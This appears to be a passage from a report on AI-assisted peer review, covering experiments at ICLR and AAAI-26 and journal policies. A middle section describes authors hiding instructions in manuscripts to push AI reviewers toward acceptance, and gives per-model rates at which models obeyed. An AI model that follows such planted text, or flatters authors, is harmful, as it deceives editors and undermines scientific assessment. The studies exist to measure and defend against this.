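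In late 2024, James Zou of Stanford University and his colleagues tested an AI assistant at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large AI conference. The assistant read a paper and one person's review of it, then privately suggested to the reviewer how to improve the review. It did not review papers itself. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

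The assistant looked for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. One reviewer, for example, asked how a method performed on Llama, an AI model made by Meta. The assistant pointed out that the paper seemed to give results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3.

The assistant started an hour after a reviewer submitted a review. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 3.5 separately drafted suggestions, a third merged the two lists, a fourth removed inaccurate or petty suggestions, and a fifth put the rest into a standard format. The system posted the suggestions only if they passed automatic tests. Only the reviewer and the organisers could see them, and the reviewer could ignore them. Each review cost about 50 cents to process.

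The team randomly divided the papers into three equal groups, in which the assistant covered all, half or none of the reviews. Reviewers who received suggestions revised 26.6 percent of their 18,946 reviews, compared with 9.4 percent in the control group. This comparison leaves out 3,521 reviews assigned to the assistant that got no suggestions, mostly because they were already well written. An intention-to-treat analysis would include them and put the revision rate at 22.4 percent or more, so the assistant still raised the rate by at least 13 percentage points.

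The revisions were modest. Reviews assigned to the assistant grew by an average of 14 words more than the others. Reviewers adopted about 12,200 of the nearly 70,000 suggestions, according to a count made with Claude. The team then picked 100 revised reviews whose writers had adopted most of the suggestions they received. Two AI researchers compared these with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89 percent of the time. This shows that following the suggestions usually helped, but not that the average review got much better.

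The assistant did not significantly change reviewers' scores or the conference's acceptance rate, which was 32.3 percent for papers with at least one review assigned to the assistant and 30.8 percent for the rest. The organisers had not been trying to change the acceptance rate. ICLR's *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality* describes the goal as better discussion between authors and reviewers, and authors' replies were 6 percent longer for reviews assigned to the assistant.

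The experiment is weak evidence of how well AI catches errors, because Zou's team designed the assistant not to add criticisms of its own. If all of a paper's reviewers had missed a fatal flaw, the assistant would have helped them clarify their other comments without pointing out the flaw.

### An AI review for every paper at AAAI-26

The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI-26) went further and added a complete AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. The conference had received more than 30,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before, and needed over 28,000 people to review them and oversee the reviews. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues built the AI review system, and *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes it and how people responded to it.

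In the first round, the AI review was added to at least two human reviews and did not replace any. It was labeled as the AI review and gave no score or recommendation. The senior reviewers who decided which papers advanced to the second round could read it, and authors whose papers advanced could reply to it.

The AI model made five passes over each paper, assessing in turn its framing of the problem, clarity, experiments, correctness and significance. It could run code to check calculations, and search the web for earlier research when judging significance. The model then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. Another automatic check looked for problems such as reviews that revealed the authors' names, and a person inspected the results. The whole run took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper, which OpenAI paid as a conference sponsor.

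Biswas and colleagues invited authors and reviewers to rate both kinds of review by how much they agreed with nine statements, on a scale from −2 to 2. They received 2,009 responses about AI reviews and 3,825 about human ones. The AI reviews did better on six of the nine. The table gives their five largest advantages and their three disadvantages.

| Quality of the review | Difference between AI and human reviews (minus means AI did worse) |
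|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raising points nobody had considered | +0.61 |
| Suggesting improvements to the presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggesting improvements to the research design | +0.49 |
| Thoroughness | +0.48 |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Avoiding technical errors of its own | −0.22 |
| Not overemphasising minor issues | −0.38 |

The respondents were volunteers who knew which reviews came from an AI model, so their attitude to AI could have affected their ratings. Authors also supplied 65 percent of the responses about human reviews but only 29 percent of those about AI reviews. If authors rate reviews of their own papers more harshly than other readers do, that would lower the human reviews' averages more. The differences between the AI and human ratings were smaller among the conference's reviewers than among authors, so the table probably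 overstates how much the reviewers preferred the AI reviews.

The reviewers' answers to other questions suggest that AI and human reviews catch different things. About 47 percent agreed that the AI review had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 21 percent disagreed. But 49 percent agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught, and 14 percent disagreed. Only 14 percent said the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

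In written comments, people complained most often that the AI reviews judged a paper's novelty and importance poorly. They also complained about nitpicking, excessive length, misread equations and tables, and a shallow understanding of particular fields. The scientists who rated reviews of *Nature* papers for Kim and colleagues had made some of the same complaints.

Because the survey measures opinions, Biswas and colleagues also tested how well the system catches errors. They had an AI model insert 783 errors into copies of papers from the previous year's conference, one per copy, and compared the full system with a single request for a review.

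| Type of planted error | Found with a single request | Found by the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Framing of the problem | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Experiments | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All | 43% | 64% |

The system was weakest at catching errors about significance, which fits the written complaints. The final editing was part of the problem, because the pass devoted to significance found 53 percent of these errors but the finished reviews mentioned only 45 percent.

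AAAI-26 can't show whether AI reviews lead to better decisions, because every paper got one, leaving no control group. A later conference could test this by showing the AI review to the decision-makers for a random half of the papers, then having specialists look for serious errors in the accepted papers from both halves.

### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

Many reviewers use AI without being asked to. *Detecting LLM-generated peer reviews* cites an estimate that at least 15.8 percent of the reviews at ICLR in 2024 were AI-assisted, and that these reviews often recommended papers more strongly than reviews written by people alone. Some authors have tried to exploit reviewers' use of AI by hiding instructions to AI models in their manuscripts, where human readers won't notice them.

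In November 2026, Taylor & Francis retracted a paper from *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering* over such an instruction. The publisher said the paper had breached its editorial policies, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026). Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes how Nick Brown, a visiting scholar at Linnaeus University in Sweden, searched for hidden instructions, found one in a manuscript its authors had posted online, and reported it on PubPeer. The journal version of that manuscript doesn't contain the instruction.

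Hidden instructions in manuscripts worked extremely well on older, smaller models. *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models* (Choi, Jun and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, 2026) tested Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini on four versions of a urology paper, three of which contained planted flaws. The models never recommended acceptance without the hidden text, but did so nearly every time when it was present. Even when told to be strict, two of the models still always recommended acceptance of the papers with hidden text, and the third asked for only minor revisions to every version.

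The hidden text also made the models miss more errors. The share of reviews that found every planted flaw fell from 18.9 to 8.5 percent overall, and from 56.3 to 25.6 percent when the flaws were in the methods section. A model may therefore catch far fewer errors in a manipulated manuscript than its detection rate on unmanipulated ones suggests.

*Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection* (Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 180 real manuscripts in cardiology and critical care. The researchers first asked each model whether to accept the manuscript, then inserted hidden text that argued for the opposite. The models reversed their recommendations in 84.4 percent of cases. Warning them to disregard such text reduced this only to 76.8 percent.

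Those figures mostly show how easily hidden text can turn an acceptance into a rejection, because the models initially accepted 89 percent of the manuscripts. A dishonest author would want to turn a rejection into an acceptance, and the results below cover the 77 cases where a model first recommended rejection.

| Model | Changed from reject to accept | Changed from reject to accept despite the warning |
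|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 25 of 27 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15 of 32 | 3 of 32 |
| All four | 58 of 77 (75%) | 31 of 77 (40%) |

The warning helped much more against the kind of manipulation that authors have a reason to attempt, especially with Claude Opus 4. Some of these changes might have happened anyway, because a model that accepts most papers could reject one on a first reading and accept it on a second. Tomazini and colleagues did not repeat the test without hidden text, so the size of this effect is unknown. Such variation can't explain the results for DeepSeek-V3, which accepted 177 manuscripts and then rejected all 177 when they contained hidden instructions to reject them.

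Some newer models resist hidden instructions much better. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models score 898 AI conference papers out of 10, with and without hidden instructions. Among papers that each model originally scored below 8, the instructions raised GPT-5.4's score for 9.5 percent and lifted fewer than 2 percent to 8 or more. Claude Haiku 4.5 was about as resistant. Gemini 3 Flash raised its score for 76 percent and gave 71 percent at least 8.

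Recently released models can still be vulnerable to hidden instructions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the newest model in the test, did about as badly as Gemini 3 Flash. The *Science News* article *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026) is right about many models but not all. None of these studies tested Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol. The results for GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 suggest that these two untested models would resist simple hidden instructions, but a journal should test that before relying on either. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Gal, 2026) reports that authors can also raise the scores that fairly recent models give by roughly a point out of 10 without hiding anything or changing the science.

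Conference organisers have used the same weakness to catch reviewers who use AI. NeurIPS 2026 bans reviewers from uploading papers to AI chatbots, and its organisers put hidden messages in papers to make AI models use telltale phrases in their reviews. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* reports that the messages are effective, but some researchers think they erode trust. The messages only catch reviewers whose AI model follows them, so they will probably catch fewer as models improve. Authors who hide instructions to AI models in their papers also face penalties, since ICLR now treats this as research misconduct.

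### What medical journals allow

Medical journals mostly restrict what reviewers may do with AI. Many follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which added a section on AI in January (ICMJE, 2026). Under ICMJE's *Use of AI by Reviewers*, reviewers must follow the journal's policy or ask permission before using AI. They should also tell the journal that they used it and make sure what they submit is valid. In *Editors' Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI*, ICMJE tells editors and reviewers not to upload a manuscript to an AI system that can't assure confidentiality, unless the authors explicitly agree.

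Individual journals differ in how much they allow:

| Journal | Policy on AI in peer review |
|---|---|
| *BMJ* | Reviewers must declare AI that they use to improve their writing, and must not put manuscripts into public AI tools that can't guarantee security |
| *JAMA* and *The Lancet* | Reviewers must not upload manuscripts to AI tools or use AI as a reviewer |
| *NEJM* | Follows the ICMJE's guidance for reviewers |
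| *NEJM AI* | The journal itself combines human and AI review for selected papers |

The first row comes from BMJ's *AI use*, the second from Tomazini and colleagues, and the third from a policy guide by BioRender. *NEJM AI*, a sister journal of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, aims to review the selected papers within seven days, according to the newsletter Scalene.

Tomazini and colleagues also cite a survey of the top 100 medical journals, 78 of which gave guidance on AI in peer review. Of those 78, 59 percent (about 46 journals) prohibited it, and 41 percent (about 32) allowed it if reviewers kept the manuscript confidential.

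The ICMJE's main reason for its rule is confidentiality. An unpublished manuscript is a private communication from its authors, who might lose credit for a discovery if it leaked. A journal can keep manuscripts confidential by running a model on a system it controls, as Alahdab and colleagues did when they tested AI reviewers on BMJ submissions. A reviewer who pastes a manuscript into a public chatbot breaks the rule even if the review is excellent.

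The ICMJE's other main concern is responsibility. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* warns that AI can produce authoritative-sounding text that is wrong, incomplete or biased, and holds people responsible for checking it. This concern would remain even with a private system or a more accurate model, although a more accurate model would leave them fewer mistakes to find.

Rules for reviewers are hard to enforce, however. Li and colleagues cite a report in *Nature* that more than half of researchers now use AI in peer review, often against the rules. The ICML conference has responded with two sets of rules for 2026, and one lets reviewers use AI tools that protect the authors' privacy. Reviewers have less reason to use a public tool in secret if the journal offers them an approved one.

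### Proposals for changing peer review

King and Worthington come closest to proposing that AI replace human reviewers. They say earlier researchers recommended AI only as a supplement. They argue that human reviewing is slow and costly, that journals struggle to recruit reviewers, and that reviewers miss major errors. They think AI could make publication faster and less adversarial, but warn of "concerning downsides".

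The evidence on error detection supports replacing some human reviews, at least for familiar flaws in trials. The weakest of the 15 models in Rust's experiment found more planted errors than two BMJ reviewers probably would together. A journal that replaced one of its two reviewers with such a model would probably catch more of these errors. But it would lose one person's knowledge of the field and judgement of the paper's importance, which the error counts don't measure. Replacing every reviewer would be much riskier, because copies of one model tend to miss the same errors, and a hidden instruction that sways one copy would probably sway them all.

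Journals could have models screen manuscripts before human review, which would keep human reviewers and use the models for the task they have done best at in tests. An editor could run a model on each submission, send the authors its list of suspected errors, and pass the manuscript and the authors' answers to the reviewers. Choi and colleagues favour a similar but more limited approach, in which AI does structured tasks such as plagiarism checks and people remain responsible for scientific judgement. Journals may need a filter like this anyway. In Rethinking Clinical Trials' *New Podcast Episode Provides an Editor’s Perspective on the Role of AI* (2026), Roy Perlis, an editor at JAMA+ AI, complains of a growing volume of AI-generated "slop" submissions.

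Detection rates and false alarms both matter for screening, but Rust's experiment apparently did not count false alarms. Editors would also have to be careful with manuscripts in which the model finds nothing, because it may have missed an error or followed a hidden instruction. Nobody has a reason to question a clean result, whereas authors will dispute a false alarm.

Authors can also use AI to check their own drafts before submitting them. In Stanford HAI's *AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026), Zou describes AI as a fast, always available critic and says he uses it this way himself. Journals' confidentiality rules don't prevent this, because the manuscript is the authors' own, and honest authors have no reason to manipulate the model. But by the time a paper is finished, it is too late to fix errors such as biased randomisation. Researchers would gain more by having a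 model check the trial's plan before they enrol the first patient, although Rust's experiment tested the models only on finished reports.

Zou and Turner both want people to make the final decision about publication. Zou says that AI is best at finding objective, checkable problems, such as a number in a table that doesn't match the text. He says it is weaker at judging novelty or significance, where its assessments can verge on flattery. Turner argues that if a journal publishes a harmful error or unfairly rejects a paper, someone has to be accountable for the mistake and correct it.

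Leaving decisions to a human does not fully guard against AI reviewers' mistakes. An editor who accepts every AI recommendation without reading the paper is formally accountable for the decision but has not judged the paper. Some people at AAAI-26 worried that AI reviews could mislead decision-makers, and that scientists who rely on these reviews would gradually lose the skill of reviewing.

Better error detection doesn't settle who should decide whether to publish a paper. Most of the BMJ's reviewers reached the right decision without finding every error, and finding every error would not always be enough. Suppose a flawless trial shows that a new blood pressure drug works about as well as five existing ones. A model would correctly find no methodological errors, but the editor would still have to decide whether doctors need to read about it.
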